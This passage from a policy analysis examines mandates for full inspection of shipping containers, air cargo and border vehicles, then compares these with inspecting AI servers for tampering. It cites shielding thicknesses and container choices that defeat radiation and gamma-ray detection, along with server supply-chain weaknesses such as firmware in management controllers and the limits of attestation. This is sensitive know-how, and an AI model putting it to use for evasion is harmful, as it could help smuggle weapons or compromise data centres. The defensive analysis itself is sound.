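With k bad containers, each escapes with probability 1 − fs. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of catching at least one is

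1 − (1 − fs)^k.

For targeting, h replaces f, where h is the probability that the bad container is among those selected. Targeting beats random selection only if h is greater than f. In CBP's 2012 figures, the risk scores flagged bad shipments 1.75 times as often as harmless ones. If that ratio held when CBP selected 5 percent of containers, h would be about 8.75 percent.

| Bad containers | Random 5% | Targeted 5% | All containers |
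|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 7% | 80% |
| 10 | 34% | 52% | over 99.9% |
| 50 | 87% | 97% | over 99.9% |

*Chance of catching at least one bad container, with a sensitivity of 80 percent.*

The targeted column assumes that attackers don't learn to look like ordinary shippers, which could push h below 5 percent.

Catching at least one of ten containers is very useful against a drug gang, because one seizure can expose a whole route. It would be much less reassuring if the other nine held bombs. Even scanning every container at 80 percent sensitivity would have only an 11 percent chance of catching all ten.

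The independence assumption also overstates how well full scanning works when there are many bad containers. Suppose a smuggler's shielding either always or never defeats the scanner, and the 80 percent is the chance that it never does. Scanning ten containers with the same shielding then has an 80 percent chance of catching at least one, the same as scanning one container.

### The number of false alarms

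The number of false alarms is roughly the number of containers imaged times the false alarm rate. At a rate of 1 percent, imaging all 12 million containers would give officers 120,000 false alarms to resolve each year, compared with 6,000 if they imaged 5 percent.

That 1 percent is an assumption. Southampton's radiation monitors had a measured rate of 1.2 percent, but there seems to be no published rate for officers reading images. Wein and colleagues assumed that 5 percent of imaged containers would raise an alarm because of an unexpected object, and that another 10 percent would be too dense to see through. If every container were imaged and officers opened all of these, they would open 1.8 million a year. The researchers allowed a team of five one hour per container, so this would occupy about 4,500 full-time workers.

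Full scanning and random sampling produce the same number of false alarms per weapon caught, because false alarms and catches both rise in proportion to the share of containers scanned. Only better targeting or a better test improves the ratio. Full scanning can be harder to run well, since officers who face twenty times as many alarms may start to rush through them.

Almost every alarm would be false. In Merrick and McLay's base case, 10 billion containers would set off about 250 million radiation alarms, of which four would be real. At the traffic they assumed, it would take about 490 years to import that many containers. An officer could spend a career resolving alarms without seeing a real one, which would make it hard to stay alert.

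### Could the machines find a shielded weapon?

Sensitivity depends on how the attacker hides the weapon. Wein and colleagues therefore modeled inspection in 2006 as a game in which the US government moves first, deciding which containers to test and how readily each test should raise an alarm, within limits on budget and queues. The terrorists then choose how much shielding to use, whether to use a 20-foot or 40-foot container, and whether to ship through a company in CBP's trusted-shipper program. The government tries to maximize the probability of detection, assuming the terrorists will make the choices that minimize it.

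A container in the model faces three obstacles before any machine tests it:

- An attempt to infiltrate a trusted shipper fails 20 percent of the time.
- Somebody notices a broken seal 5 percent of the time.
- The targeting software flags a weapon from an ordinary shipper 5 percent of the time, and one from a trusted shipper never.

The policy at the time was to test only containers the software had flagged. In the model, this policy detects at most 9.75 percent of weapons sent through ordinary shippers and 24 percent of those sent through trusted ones, however much the government spends on machines. Both figures follow from the three assumptions. With perfect machines, the chance of detection is 1 − 0.95 × 0.95 for an ordinary shipper and 1 − 0.80 × 0.95 for a trusted one.

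The paper's best-known finding, that the existing system would catch a shielded weapon only about 10 percent of the time, is an estimate. The researchers admitted that they chose the three probabilities behind it somewhat arbitrarily, though they tried to err on the high side. Their 5 percent for the software is at least close to the 6.3 percent that CBP later measured on its substitutes for terrorist shipments.

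Checking every container for radiation does not reliably catch a well-shielded weapon. A neutron detector works extremely well against a plutonium weapon behind less than 10 centimeters of lithium hydride, which absorbs neutrons, but is nearly useless when the shielding is thicker than 20 centimeters. The terrorists in the model use almost 85 centimeters, the most that a weight limit of 13,000 pounds allows. *Detecting Nuclear Materials Smuggling* (Gaukler, Li and colleagues, 2012) described inspection at US ports as relying heavily on passive radiation detectors and risk scores, which are the two weakest defenses in the model against a well-shielded weapon.

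Imaging does better. Gamma rays could reveal the weapon in a 40-foot container loosely packed with steel, but not in a 20-foot container packed twice as densely, so the terrorists choose the dense container. Detection in the model approaches 100 percent only if officers image every container and open all those that gamma rays cannot penetrate. The 2007 law requires imaging but does not require anyone to open the dense containers, so a port could comply fully and leave them almost unprotected. High-energy X-rays penetrate 41 centimeters of steel, compared with 16 for gamma rays. They would reveal the weapon in the dense container and roughly halve the cost of the program.

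If terrorists were limited to less than 25 centimeters of shielding, a slower radiation scan of up to ten minutes would detect a plutonium weapon 80 percent of the time, at less than a tenth of the cost of widespread imaging and opening of containers. The slower scan would not help detect a uranium weapon, which gives off too little radiation.

Two other assumptions make full scanning look better than it probably is. The model assumes that nobody puts a weapon into a container after it enters the port, though this possibility was John Mica's main objection in the House debate. It also assumes that an officer will notice a weapon 100 percent of the time when the image is good enough to show the shielding. Wein and colleagues themselves called this somewhat naive, and they had a counterexample. ABC News journalists had shipped 15 pounds of depleted uranium in a lead-lined steel pipe, and the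 officer on duty missed it, although it was clearly visible when somebody looked at the scan again later. This is a single case, but unlike the 100 percent figure, it comes from a real inspection.

The paper also considered tamper-resistant electronic seals, which resemble what Jerrold Nadler had wanted in the 2007 law. If a $100 seal caught 95 percent of intrusions, a rate the researchers assumed for illustration, detection would rise above 95 percent without any scanning. A seal would not help if terrorists ran the company that packed the container.

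Wein and colleagues strongly criticized targeting, but they did not insist on testing everything. They recommended testing 20 to 40 percent of trusted containers at random, in addition to those the software flags, because they thought a detection probability of 20 to 40 percent might be enough to deter terrorists. With 12 million containers arriving a year, the random tests would cover 2.3 to 4.7 million, four to eight times as many as CBP images now.

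### Does scanning deter if nobody follows up?

Merrick and McLay studied a narrower choice between checking every container for radiation and checking none. In their base case, checking every container was not worth the cost because false alarms were too expensive. They then examined how much deterrence would change that result.

With scanning, the expected loss from an attack is $10 per container, and the scan itself costs $6. If CBP stopped scanning, it would save the $6, but the expected loss would rise in proportion to the likelihood of a smuggling attempt. Scanning is therefore worthwhile if stopping it would make an attempt at least 1.6 times as likely. That threshold falls to 1.24 times if an attack costs $100 billion instead of $40 billion, and rises to 3.4 times if it costs $10 billion.

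This approach is sensible because officials can judge whether the deterrent effect is above or below the threshold without estimating it exactly. But the $16 figure is based on the assumption that CBP scans the containers and then ignores the alarms, since inspecting after every alarm would cost more than it saved. The scanners would therefore work as a deterrent only as long as nobody found out that CBP was ignoring the alarms.

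If CBP inspected after every alarm, the cost per container would be $6 for the scan, $15 for inspections and about $2.80 for attacks that still got through. The total of $23.80 raises the threshold to about 2.4, so stopping the scans would have to more than double the chance of an attempt, rather than raise it by 60 percent.

Merrick and McLay also concluded that a much better detector would not change the decision, but their own inputs seem to contradict this. They considered a detector that rarely raised an alarm for harmless radioactive goods, cutting the false alarm rate from 2.5 percent to about 0.03 percent. After an alarm from this detector, the expected loss would be about $25,600, so a $600 inspection would clearly be worthwhile. Scanning and following up would cost about $9 per container, slightly less than the $10 expected loss from doing nothing.

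The discrepancy appears to come from their decision tree, which gives an attack the same probability whether or not officers have inspected the container. The mistake makes no difference in the base case, where inspection isn't worth its cost either way. It does matter for the choice of technology, because on these figures a detector that can tell a bomb from a load of tiles could narrowly justify universal scanning, even without a deterrent effect.

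Merrick and McLay's model cannot show whether inspecting a random sample would be better still. They pointed out that random inspections would deter some attackers at a lower cost, but that modeling this would have required them to estimate how deterrence varies with the share of containers inspected.

### How much inspection would deter an attacker?

In *Deterring the Smuggling of Nuclear Weapons in Container Freight*, Haphuriwat, Bier and Willis (2011) tried to find the share of containers the United States must inspect to deter smuggling. They modeled a government that chooses how many containers to inspect and whether to threaten retaliation, and an attacker who then decides whether to smuggle a weapon. They concluded that the United States would probably have to inspect every container without the threat of severe retaliation, but that a credible threat might make partial inspection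 sufficient.

Shan and Zhuang (2014), in *Modeling Credible Retaliation Threats in Deterring the Smuggling of Nuclear Weapons*, restated the model and extended it. For a single weapon, the attacker goes ahead if

(1 − fs) × (V − R₁) − fs × R₀ − C > 0.

V is what a successful smuggling attempt is worth to the attacker, and C is the cost of acquiring and smuggling the weapon. R₁ is what retaliation would cost the attacker after a success, and R₀ is what it would cost after a foiled attempt. Setting the expression to zero gives the share that the government must inspect:

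f = (1/s) × [1 − (C + R₀) / (V − R₁ + R₀)].

The best estimates in the original model put V at $3 trillion, C at $500 million to $1 billion and R₁ at $2.98 trillion. R₀ was either zero or $50 billion. With C at $1 billion, the formula gives these results:

| When the attacker expects retaliation | Share to inspect if the test never misses | Share to inspect if it detects 80% of weapons |
|---|---|---|
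| Never | 99.97% | not even 100% is enough |
| After a success only | 95% | not even 100% is enough |
| After a foiled attempt only | 98% | not even 100% is enough |
| After either | 27% | 34% |

Without retaliation, the attacker risks $1 billion to gain $3 trillion, so even a one-in-a-thousand chance of success is worth taking, and no realistic test is good enough to deter them. Threatening to retaliate only after a successful attack, or only after a foiled one, doesn't help much. Threatening both cuts the share of containers that must be inspected to 27 percent with a perfect test, because retaliation after a success wipes out most of the potential gain, and retaliation after a foiled attempt then costs the attacker more than the gain that remains.

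The 27 percent should not guide policy, because it depends on the difference between two very large guesses. A successful attack is worth $3 trillion to the attacker and the punishment is $2.98 trillion, which leaves a net gain of $20 billion. If the punishment were $2.9 trillion, less than 3 percent lower, the required share would rise from 27 to 66 percent. If it were slightly more than $3 trillion, the threat alone would deter the attacker without any inspections. Haphuriwat and colleagues reported that their general conclusions held when they varied the parameters. That may well be true of the conclusion that retaliation matters, but the exact percentage changes greatly with small changes in the guesses.

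The threat of retaliation also has to be believable. Shan and Zhuang added a final stage in which the government decides whether to carry it out. The government retaliates only if backing down would do it more harm, through lost reputation and public support, than retaliating would. In their single-weapon examples, the required inspection level returns to 100 percent once the attacker doubts that the United States would retaliate after a successful attack. A terrorist group may have no territory to attack, so the threat might have to be aimed at the state that supplied the weapon. Investigators would then have to trace the weapon, which should be easier if it is recovered intact from a foiled attempt than if only debris remains.

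Lesser crimes are easier to deter. If losing the goods is the only penalty, a smuggler who pays $50,000 for rifles and could sell them for $100,000 breaks even when the chance of losing them is 50 percent. *Analytical method to identify the number of containers to inspect* (Bier and Haphuriwat, 2011) treats nuclear bombs, dirty bombs and assault rifles as threats that a single inspection policy has to handle. Inspecting enough containers to deter gunrunners might have almost no effect on a group with a nuclear weapon.

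### Why the models disagree

The models differ mainly in how much the attacker loses if the weapon is detected. Wein and colleagues suggested that a 20 to 40 percent chance of detection might deter a nuclear attack. In the model by Haphuriwat and colleagues, even a 99 percent chance would not deter an attack if there is no retaliation. Haphuriwat and colleagues value the lost weapon at what it cost to obtain, at most a few billion dollars. Wein and colleagues did not explain their range, but it makes more sense if a group has only one weapon and could not replace it.

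Such a group would lose the chance to use the weapon in some other way. Suppose it has a probability q of getting the weapon into the country by another route. If the routes otherwise cost the same, it will choose a container only if

1 − fs > q.

With a made-up q of 70 percent, a 30 percent chance of detection is enough to make the group avoid containers, though it could still attack another way. The 30 percent figure is in the middle of the range Wein and colleagues proposed. Both models could be roughly right, since modest inspection might drive an attacker away from containers, while only near-certain detection on every route, or a credible punishment, would stop the attempt altogether.

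### Other ways into the country

CBO warned that if the United States scanned many more containers, the alternatives could become more attractive to smugglers, such as trucks and trains from Mexico or Canada, tunnels, other kinds of commercial ships, and private yachts and aircraft. It said it was unclear how much any of its options would reduce nuclear smuggling overall.

Kochems and Carafano (2006) took this argument furthest in *One Hundred Percent Cargo Scanning and Cargo Seals*, a Heritage Foundation paper. They thought terrorists would already prefer an oil tanker, a car carrier, a grain ship or a private boat. Terrorists could sail straight to their target, or land in Mexico, Canada or the Caribbean and cross a remote stretch of border. In the paper's view, scanning every container would create a bottleneck that attackers could easily bypass.

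They offered no evidence that the other routes are safer for a smuggler, although the argument depends on that claim. A private boat needs a crew and a landing place, and someone then has to drive the weapon to its target. Each step gives the authorities another chance to notice. A container can arrive among thousands of others with no member of the group nearby. Forcing an attacker onto a worse route therefore has some value, even if the attack goes ahead.

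Suppose CBP images 5 percent of containers at random with 80 percent sensitivity, so that a weapon gets through 96 percent of the time. Scanning every container would reduce this to 20 percent. But if another route works 70 percent of the time, the attacker would switch to it, and the overall chance of success would fall by 26 percentage points, from 96 to 70 percent, instead of by 76.

CBP would get the full benefit well before it scanned every container. At 80 percent sensitivity, the container route is no better than the alternative once CBP scans 37.5 percent of containers, and further scanning only worsens a route that is already unused. If the other route worked 30 percent of the time, CBP would have to scan 87.5 percent of containers to get the full benefit. If it worked 97 percent of the time, as Kochems and Carafano in effect believed, scanning more containers would achieve nothing.

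This is a reasonable argument for spreading effort across routes, but a weaker one against scanning containers at all. The National Academies' *Nuclear Terrorism* (2024) called for stronger detection both inside the global trade system and along smuggling routes outside it. Wein and colleagues also wanted estimates of how likely the authorities would be to catch a fishing boat or a private plane. Without those estimates, nobody can say what share of containers CBP should scan.

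An attacker can't do this calculation accurately either. The Congressional Research Service's *Detection of Nuclear Weapons and Materials* (2010) argued that continuing improvements in detection make terrorists uncertain, which deters them more than the machines' capabilities alone would. Uncertainty could instead weaken deterrence if a group underestimated the machines, but a group with one irreplaceable weapon has good reason to be cautious.

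### No test against the real threat

In October 2009, GAO reported no known incidents of anyone using a container to transport a weapon of mass destruction, although criminals had used containers to smuggle conventional weapons, people and drugs. Neither full scanning nor risk targeting was therefore known to have faced, by then, the threat it was meant to stop.

The lack of incidents is weak evidence that inspection deters anyone. Terrorists may have been unable to get a weapon, or may have preferred another route. At Merrick and McLay's one-in-ten chance of an attempt per decade, nine decades out of ten would pass without one. Even at three in ten, a decade without an attempt would be more likely than not.

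Drug seizures are a poor substitute for the missing evidence. A drug gang can send fifty containers, lose several and still make money, so customs keeps getting new examples to learn from. A group with one bomb would give customs at most one example, and the people who packed it would probably have studied what customs usually finds.

There is also little evidence about everyday performance. *Combating nuclear smuggling*, a 2019 study based on interviews and a survey of people who work with radiation detectors at ports, noted that few researchers had examined how these programs run from day to day. The easiest unknown to measure is the sensitivity of the whole process, including the officer who looks at the image. Wein and colleagues urged the government to test it with red teams, groups that pose as attackers and try to get a mock weapon past inspectors. Enough test shipments like the one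 ABC News sent would provide a measured figure to replace the 80 percent assumed in these calculations, but they would not show how many real attackers the inspections had deterred.

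## Which other laws demanded 100 percent inspection, and what became of them?

Congress has set a goal of full inspection at least three other times since 2006, with different results. By April 2009, about 98 percent of the containers arriving at American ports were passing through radiation monitors. Airlines and their suppliers reported inspecting all the cargo on domestic passenger flights by the August 2010 deadline. But CBP imaged only 8 percent of passenger vehicles at land border crossings in fiscal 2024.

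### Radiation monitors at American ports

The customs service began buying radiation portal monitors in 2002, four years before Congress required them. A section of the 2006 SAFE Port Act titled *Domestic radiation detection and imaging* set a deadline of December 31, 2007, for scanning every container that entered through the 22 busiest seaports. CBP's own goal was broader, to scan all arriving containers before they left any American port.

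The program started slowly. In March 2006 GAO reported that DHS had installed 670 monitors and was unlikely to reach its goal of 3,034 by September 2009. DHS had trouble agreeing with seaport operators on where to put the monitors and how to check rail cars efficiently. It also took a long time to review the information it had to give Congress before releasing funds.

Coverage at seaports nevertheless rose from about 20 percent to 90 percent in two years, according to Michael Chertoff, then Secretary of Homeland Security, in MHL News' *The US to Step Up Scanning of Inbound Cargo Containers*. By April 2009, when GAO put coverage at about 98 percent, CBP had 409 monitors at domestic ports. With fiscal 2008 volumes and even traffic, each would have checked only about 64 containers a day. The uncovered 2 percent would have been roughly 200,000 containers a year.

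This was much easier than scanning at foreign ports. The test is quick, and officers get involved only when it raises an alarm, whereas they have to study every X-ray image. A container that ends its sea journey in the United States must also leave the terminal by road or rail, so CBP can check it on the way out, but a container transshipped overseas may never pass a gate. The federal government bought the monitors and its own officers run them, so no foreign government had to agree or pay.

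The mandate also required less. CBP came close to full coverage, but with a test that a careful attacker could probably defeat. Wein and colleagues calculated that thick enough shielding would hide even a plutonium weapon from a radiation detector, and a monitor at an American port cannot stop a bomb from going off in the ship's hold.

False alarms turned out to be manageable. Starting in April 2014, CBP adopted new monitor settings that cut alarms at seaports by an average of 78 percent, according to MarineLink. Merrick and McLay assumed that 2.5 percent of containers set off alarms. At that rate, 12 million containers a year would have produced 300,000 alarms before the change and 66,000 after it. The new settings are an improvement only if they detect real threats as well as the old ones did. GAO's *Radiation Portal Monitors* (2016) reported that DHS also planned to upgrade monitors at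 busy ports to models that could better distinguish threats from natural radiation.

Keeping the monitors working has been harder. A monitor that can no longer detect radiation stays silent, just as a working one does when there is nothing to detect. *CBP and CWMD Need to Improve Monitoring and Maintenance* (2022), an audit by the DHS inspector general, found that the monitors had no built-in way to warn officers of a failure. CBP required officers to check that each monitor could still detect radioactive material, but some ports had left this check out of their written procedures. CBP tracked how much of the time its monitors were available, but that figure does not show whether they still worked properly.

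The sensor panels also wear out. CBP examined 1,095 of them in 2018 and replaced the worst, but had not done so again by the time of the audit. The DHS office that helps manage the program offered to analyze the data, but CBP declined. In January 2021, while the audit was under way, CBP told ports to restore the missing checks. Officials complained that the report ignored the program's successes, and the audit did not show that large numbers of monitors had failed. But the published version blacks out the number of degraded panels, so the public cannot tell what share of containers passes a properly working detector.

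### Cargo on passenger planes

The 2007 act that contains the overseas container rule also required DHS to set up a system for inspecting half of all cargo on passenger planes by February 2009 and all of it by August 2010. This "screening" means X-raying the cargo, testing it for traces of explosives, having a dog sniff it or opening it, and checking the paperwork does not count.

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), the part of DHS responsible for aviation security, concluded that airlines could not do all the inspections at airports without causing backlogs and flight delays, so it created a voluntary program that let other companies inspect cargo earlier. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2010) describes the process. A factory, warehouse or freight forwarder (a company that collects cargo from many shippers and books it onto flights) applied for certification. TSA or an approved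 outside firm evaluated its security, and TSA ran background checks on certain employees. The company then inspected cargo with approved methods and kept it secure until the airline took it. It had to renew its certification every three years.

TSA hoped that airlines would inspect about a third of domestic cargo, freight forwarders another third, and shippers and independent inspection companies together the rest. By March 2010 the airlines were inspecting about 35 percent, with some help from TSA, and forwarders 32 percent, but shippers and independent companies only 2 percent. The total had risen by about nine percentage points in 13 months and had to rise by another 32 in the next five months. GAO doubted that this was possible without disrupting trade.

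On August 1, TSA announced that it had reached 100 percent inspection of cargo on domestic and outbound flights. *Air Cargo Screening Mandate Begins* (2010) reported that more than half of the inspections now took place before cargo reached the airport, and that TSA had certified 920 facilities. Five months earlier, GAO had counted 583 participants.

The late jump is plausible. Until the deadline, airlines could meet their quota by inspecting cargo that was easy to inspect, and most did it for free, so other companies had little reason to join. From August, airlines could no longer carry uninspected domestic cargo on passenger planes, so a forwarder that did not inspect its own shipments risked delays at the airport.

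But it is hard to see how companies handled the difficult cargo so quickly. About three-quarters of domestic cargo on passenger planes traveled on wide-body aircraft, which commonly carry it on large pallets or in containers. TSA had not approved any machine that could inspect a loaded pallet. In May 2010 it stopped counting dog checks of pallets toward the mandate, because it doubted that the checks worked well enough. So companies had to inspect the pieces before loading them onto a pallet, or take the pallet apart. This is a good reason to inspect cargo early, but cargo inspected early must be handled securely afterwards.

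TSA's figures also came from the companies themselves. Lord (2011) told Congress in *Aviation Security*, testimony for GAO, that TSA had no way to verify them. The airlines reported totals without details of individual shipments, so TSA could not match the reports with the inspection logs kept at each site. GAO had met one forwarder that wrongly believed it was allowed to inspect nothing on some days, and another that had assembled its training materials from the internet. Between a quarter and a third of certified facilities had never had a full TSA inspection.

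TSA later improved these checks. Its inspectors now compare companies' inspection logs with their shipping documents, according to GAO. This is reasonable evidence that the inspections take place, but not that they would find a bomb. In October 2010, Air Cargo News' *US still has holes in cargo screening security* reported that the DHS inspector general had found it was still easy to smuggle explosives into the cargo of passenger planes. The inspector general's recommendations are classified, so outsiders can't judge how serious the problem was. Years later, GAO's *Air Cargo Security* found that TSA still lacked a suitable way to measure in field tests how likely a new type of scanner was to detect explosives.

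Cargo from abroad took longer because TSA has limited authority over companies outside the United States. Airlines' reports suggested that about 80 percent of it by weight was inspected in August 2010, above TSA's earlier estimate of 65 percent. TSA planned to reach 100 percent by the end of 2011. About a third of the airlines that commented on this date feared serious disruption, according to GAO's *Aviation Security* (2012). TSA postponed the deadline to December 3, 2012, and now reports that 100 percent of inbound cargo is inspected as well.

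TSA relies partly on foreign governments for this. By June 2018 it had recognized the cargo security programs of the European Union and 12 other countries as equivalent to its own. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2018) found that airlines had fully complied with the rules in 84 percent of nearly 5,000 TSA inspections over six years. TSA resolved most violations during the inspection, and a violation does not necessarily mean that a plane carried uninspected cargo. Still, TSA could not tell from its performance measures whether its work had made inbound cargo safer.

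Full inspection of one route can also leave another open. In October 2010, less than three months after the deadline, officials found two bombs about to be loaded onto US-bound cargo planes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Screening and Securing Air Cargo*. The mandate did not cover cargo planes, although they carry most inbound air cargo. The attackers seem to have avoided the stricter route, but this is one plot, and passenger planes from abroad were still carrying some uninspected cargo at the time.

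Inspection also does little good if nobody acts on the warnings. CBP uses advance shipping data to flag risky air cargo, and the airline is supposed to resolve each warning before the flight leaves. FreightWaves' *Audit recommends enhancements for DHS air cargo security programs* reported that in a random sample of 309 warnings, airlines had not fully resolved 138 before the cargo departed.

TSA estimated that certified inspection would cost companies $2.2 billion over ten years, about a tenth of CBO's low estimate for scanning containers at every foreign port. Small forwarders made up 80 percent of forwarding companies but handled 20 percent of the cargo, and most probably could not afford certification. They could pay an independent facility to inspect for them or leave inspection to the airline.

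### Vehicles at land borders

The Securing America's Ports Act of 2021 required CBP only to produce a plan for scanning, by 2027, every passenger vehicle, commercial vehicle and freight train entering by land. CBO's *H.R. 5273, Securing America's Ports Act* (2020) noted that the bill would not require CBP to achieve 100 percent scanning. Medill on the Hill, a news service of Northwestern University's journalism school, nevertheless described the act in January 2026 as a legal requirement to scan all vehicles.

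Before 2020, CBP's large imaging machines mostly stood behind the inspection booths, and officers sent only selected vehicles to them. CBP has since begun installing drive-through scanners in front of the booths, so that every vehicle in the lane is scanned unless the driver chooses an opt-out lane. Benedict (2026), in *Border Security*, testimony for GAO, gave these results:

| Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure |
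|---|---|---|
| Passenger vehicles scanned | 2% (fiscal 2020) | 8% (fiscal 2024) |
| Commercial vehicles scanned | 16% (fiscal 2020) | 27% (fiscal 2024) |
| Estimated cost to install one commercial scanner | $1.3 million (fiscal 2020) | $4.1 million (fiscal 2023) |

The low percentages partly reflect the size of the task. Judging from Benedict's traffic figures, about 98 million passenger vehicles entered by land in fiscal 2024. Eight percent of them is about 8 million, or two-thirds the number of containers that arrive by sea in a year. If officers needed one minute per image, reviewing scans of all 98 million would take them about 4,500 hours a day.

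CBP had money at the start. It received more than $2.1 billion for its imaging program in fiscal years 2019 through 2024, mostly for the new scanners. But by February 2025 only 52 of the 153 systems it had bought or ordered were fully operational. Many sites needed construction work, power lines or data connections first. CBP originally allowed one to two years for each installation and now expected to finish in December 2029. In October 2024 it estimated that each remaining commercial scanner would cost $4.2 million to $9.7 million to install.

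Installed scanners don't always run. Officials at all four CBP field offices with the new scanners in front of the booths told GAO that they sometimes lacked the staff to use them fully. In fiscal 2024, CBP's large imaging systems were available 90 percent of the time on average, against a target of 95 percent. CBP has discussed having officers review the images at regional centers, much as officers in Virginia did for containers at Port Qasim.

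Even when all 153 systems are working, CBP will be far short of the 434 it estimated in 2022 that it would need for full scanning. The 129 systems it had bought for cars and trucks on the southwest border by March 2023 could scan up to 40 percent of passenger vehicles and 70 percent of commercial ones there. CBP's plan also leaves out passenger lanes at nine crossings on that border, including the busiest, San Ysidro in California. Together the nine handle 38 percent of the border's passenger vehicles. The three busiest lack enough space in front of the booths, and CBP is still working out how to keep the imaging machines from interfering with nearby radiation detectors.

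Meeting a lower target would also take years. CBO analyzed a 2023 bill that would have required CBP to scan 40 percent of passenger vehicles and 90 percent of commercial ones by the end of fiscal 2026. CBP would have needed another 70 systems, at about $7 million each, and roughly 230 more staff. CBO expected CBP to install at most ten systems a year from 2026, so it would have finished around 2032.

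CBP's more recent figures do not show whether the rates have improved. Diane Sabatino, a senior CBP official, told Congress in January 2026 that the agency had scanned more than 17 million sea containers, rail cars and vehicles in fiscal 2025, but this total does not separate cars from trucks or containers.

In 2015 CBP set a less ambitious requirement, to inspect 100 percent of high-risk commercial vehicles and containers. A decade later, GAO found that CBP had never clearly defined "high-risk" for this purpose. CBP officials had not reported any results because they did not know how the agency had meant to measure them.

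### The four mandates compared

| Mandate | Who controls the site | Speed of the test | Who pays | Who does the work | Share achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All US-bound containers, scanned abroad | Foreign governments and terminal operators | 3–5 minutes, including image review | Law doesn't specify; mostly the US government in the trials | Law doesn't specify; CBP and host countries in the trials | 54–86% at three small ports, 3–5% at two large ones |
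| Containers at US ports, radiation only | US authorities and port operators | Drive-through, with no image to review | US government | CBP | About 98% by April 2009 |
| Cargo on passenger planes | Airlines and certified companies; foreign authorities for inbound cargo | Varies by method; no approved machine for loaded pallets | Mostly industry | Airlines, freight forwarders and some shippers | Domestic: reported 100% in August 2010. Inbound: about 80% then, reported 100% later |
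| Vehicles at land borders, imaging | US government | Drive-through, but an officer reviews each image | US government | CBP | 8% of passenger and 27% of commercial vehicles in fiscal 2024 |

US control of the site and a known payer both seem to help, but they are clearly not enough, since the land crossings have both. The radiation monitors differ from the border scanners mainly in the test they perform. A monitor checks a vehicle without anyone looking at a picture, while imaging needs an officer for every scan, as well as more space and construction. At American seaports, where CBP does both at the same sites, it checks nearly every container for radiation but images only about 5 percent. Part of that gap is a matter of policy, because Congress never told CBP to image every container there.

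Air cargo reached high coverage despite slower tests because TSA spread the work over hundreds of places. The disadvantage is that the government depends on companies to report honestly on their own inspections. CBP turned down a similar arrangement that terminal operators offered for containers in January 2009. At about the same time, TSA, which is in the same department, was expanding its certified-company program to every US airport.

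Both mandates with high coverage also applied where US authorities could stop cargo that had not passed the test. The overseas container rule has a similar provision, but DHS kept postponing the rule, and the land-border law has no such provision. Enforcement may have produced the high coverage, but it is just as plausible that DHS enforced those two mandates because companies and ports were able to meet them.

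Four cases are too few to show which of these features matters most, because there are more possible causes than cases and the causes tend to occur together. The figures in the table's last column also count different things, from containers driven past a detector to inspections that companies reported doing, and none of them is a detection rate.

Comparing domestic with inbound air cargo is more informative, because the same law and the same agency covered both. The main difference was whether TSA had authority where the inspection happened. Domestic cargo met the deadline, at least on paper, while TSA did not require full inspection of inbound cargo until 28 months later. Foreign control therefore delayed full inspection but didn't prevent it. TSA could place the duty on airlines that wanted to fly to the United States, whereas the container law did not assign the scanning to anyone.

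## How does inspecting AI servers differ from scanning containers?

Inspecting AI servers is easier than scanning containers in most practical ways. The company that owns the servers usually controls the building they arrive at, servers of the same model should match each other, and the owner can check them again after installation. But the tests are less direct. A radiation monitor responds to nuclear material itself. An altered server has no comparable signal, so an inspector has to look for differences from what the manufacturer built. The quick tests cover only part of the hardware, and the most thorough test destroys it.

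### What inspectors look for

An attacker might add a component to a circuit board, swap a genuine part for a fake, alter the firmware or replace the whole unit. This could happen at the factory, in transit or after delivery. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that nation-states and others target servers, AI chips and network equipment to install backdoors, steal intellectual property or enable sabotage.

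The most valuable thing to steal is usually a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the finished model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the cost of developing a closed model, whose weights the developer keeps private, at hundreds of millions of dollars. A thief would avoid that cost and might also get the model without the developer's safeguards.

Sabotage could be harder to notice than theft. Chips sometimes produce wrong results without any error message, and Guo and Tomlinson report that many defective chips pass the manufacturers' tests. An operator might therefore mistake sabotage for an ordinary defect and replace the part.

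An attacker could also take control of the machines. Servers commonly contain a baseboard management controller, a small separate processor that lets administrators restart, monitor and update the machine remotely. It works independently of the operating system and can install firmware. Malicious firmware can survive even after all the software is reinstalled. The Foundation for American Innovation, an American think tank, warns that a compromise of these management systems can spread across a cluster. One tampered unit could therefore do far more damage than the loss of one server.

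### The checks, from quick to slow

The quickest check is to look at the packaging, seals and serial numbers. This can catch a careless substitution, and a broken seal or wrong number is a good reason to look further. But it reveals nothing about the circuits, and a counterfeiter can print a convincing label.

Cryptographic attestation is a much stronger version of checking serial numbers. Diamond, Grayson and colleagues (2022), in *Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices*, a NIST guide, built a prototype with Dell, HP, Intel and other manufacturers. The details differ between manufacturers, but it works roughly like this:

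1. At the factory, the manufacturer records which parts are in the device and signs the record digitally. The record is tied to a security chip in the device, which holds a secret key designed never to leave it.
2. On delivery, the buyer's software checks the signature and confirms that the device contains the right security chip.
3. The software lists the parts now in the device and compares them with the factory record.
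4. The software also checks the firmware. The hard drives in the prototype, for example, returned a signed fingerprint of their firmware to compare with the manufacturer's value. Each request included a new random number, so an attacker could not reuse an old answer.

This takes little work per device. An administrator starts the server from the network and runs a script, and the buyer can repeat the check while the server is in use. It is the most plausible way to check every server in a large fleet regularly.

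The NIST team tested the prototype by giving it another machine's record and by changing the hardware of a simulated computer, and it flagged both mismatches. But the team did not ask anyone to try to defeat the system, so the tests did not show that it could catch a skilled attacker. CBP's tests of its targeting rules with mock shipments had the same weakness. The prototype also covered laptops, three servers and three hard drives, but no AI chips or network switches.

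Attestation can miss an added part that the software can't detect, and the NIST guide excludes anything a buyer can't verify electronically. If somebody altered the device at the factory before the manufacturer signed the record, the record will match the altered device. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protecting AI companies from the most capable states, warns that an attacker who modifies a chip during manufacturing can bypass every other security mechanism. It adds that the makers of commercial AI chips do not design the chips' security features to withstand physical attacks.

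False alarms in server inspections would come largely from repairs. When a technician replaces a memory module, the server no longer matches its factory record and fails the check until somebody updates the record. Guo and Tomlinson report that hardware in large AI data centers fails daily and sometimes hourly. If each failure led to one new part, hourly failures would produce 8,760 mismatches a year. Good record-keeping could prevent most of these alarms, but not the ones that container scanners raise over ceramic tiles, which are naturally slightly radioactive.

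Weighing a server is simple and might reveal a missing or extra board, but normal variation in weight between servers could hide a small chip. There seem to be no published trials of weighing servers to detect tampering.

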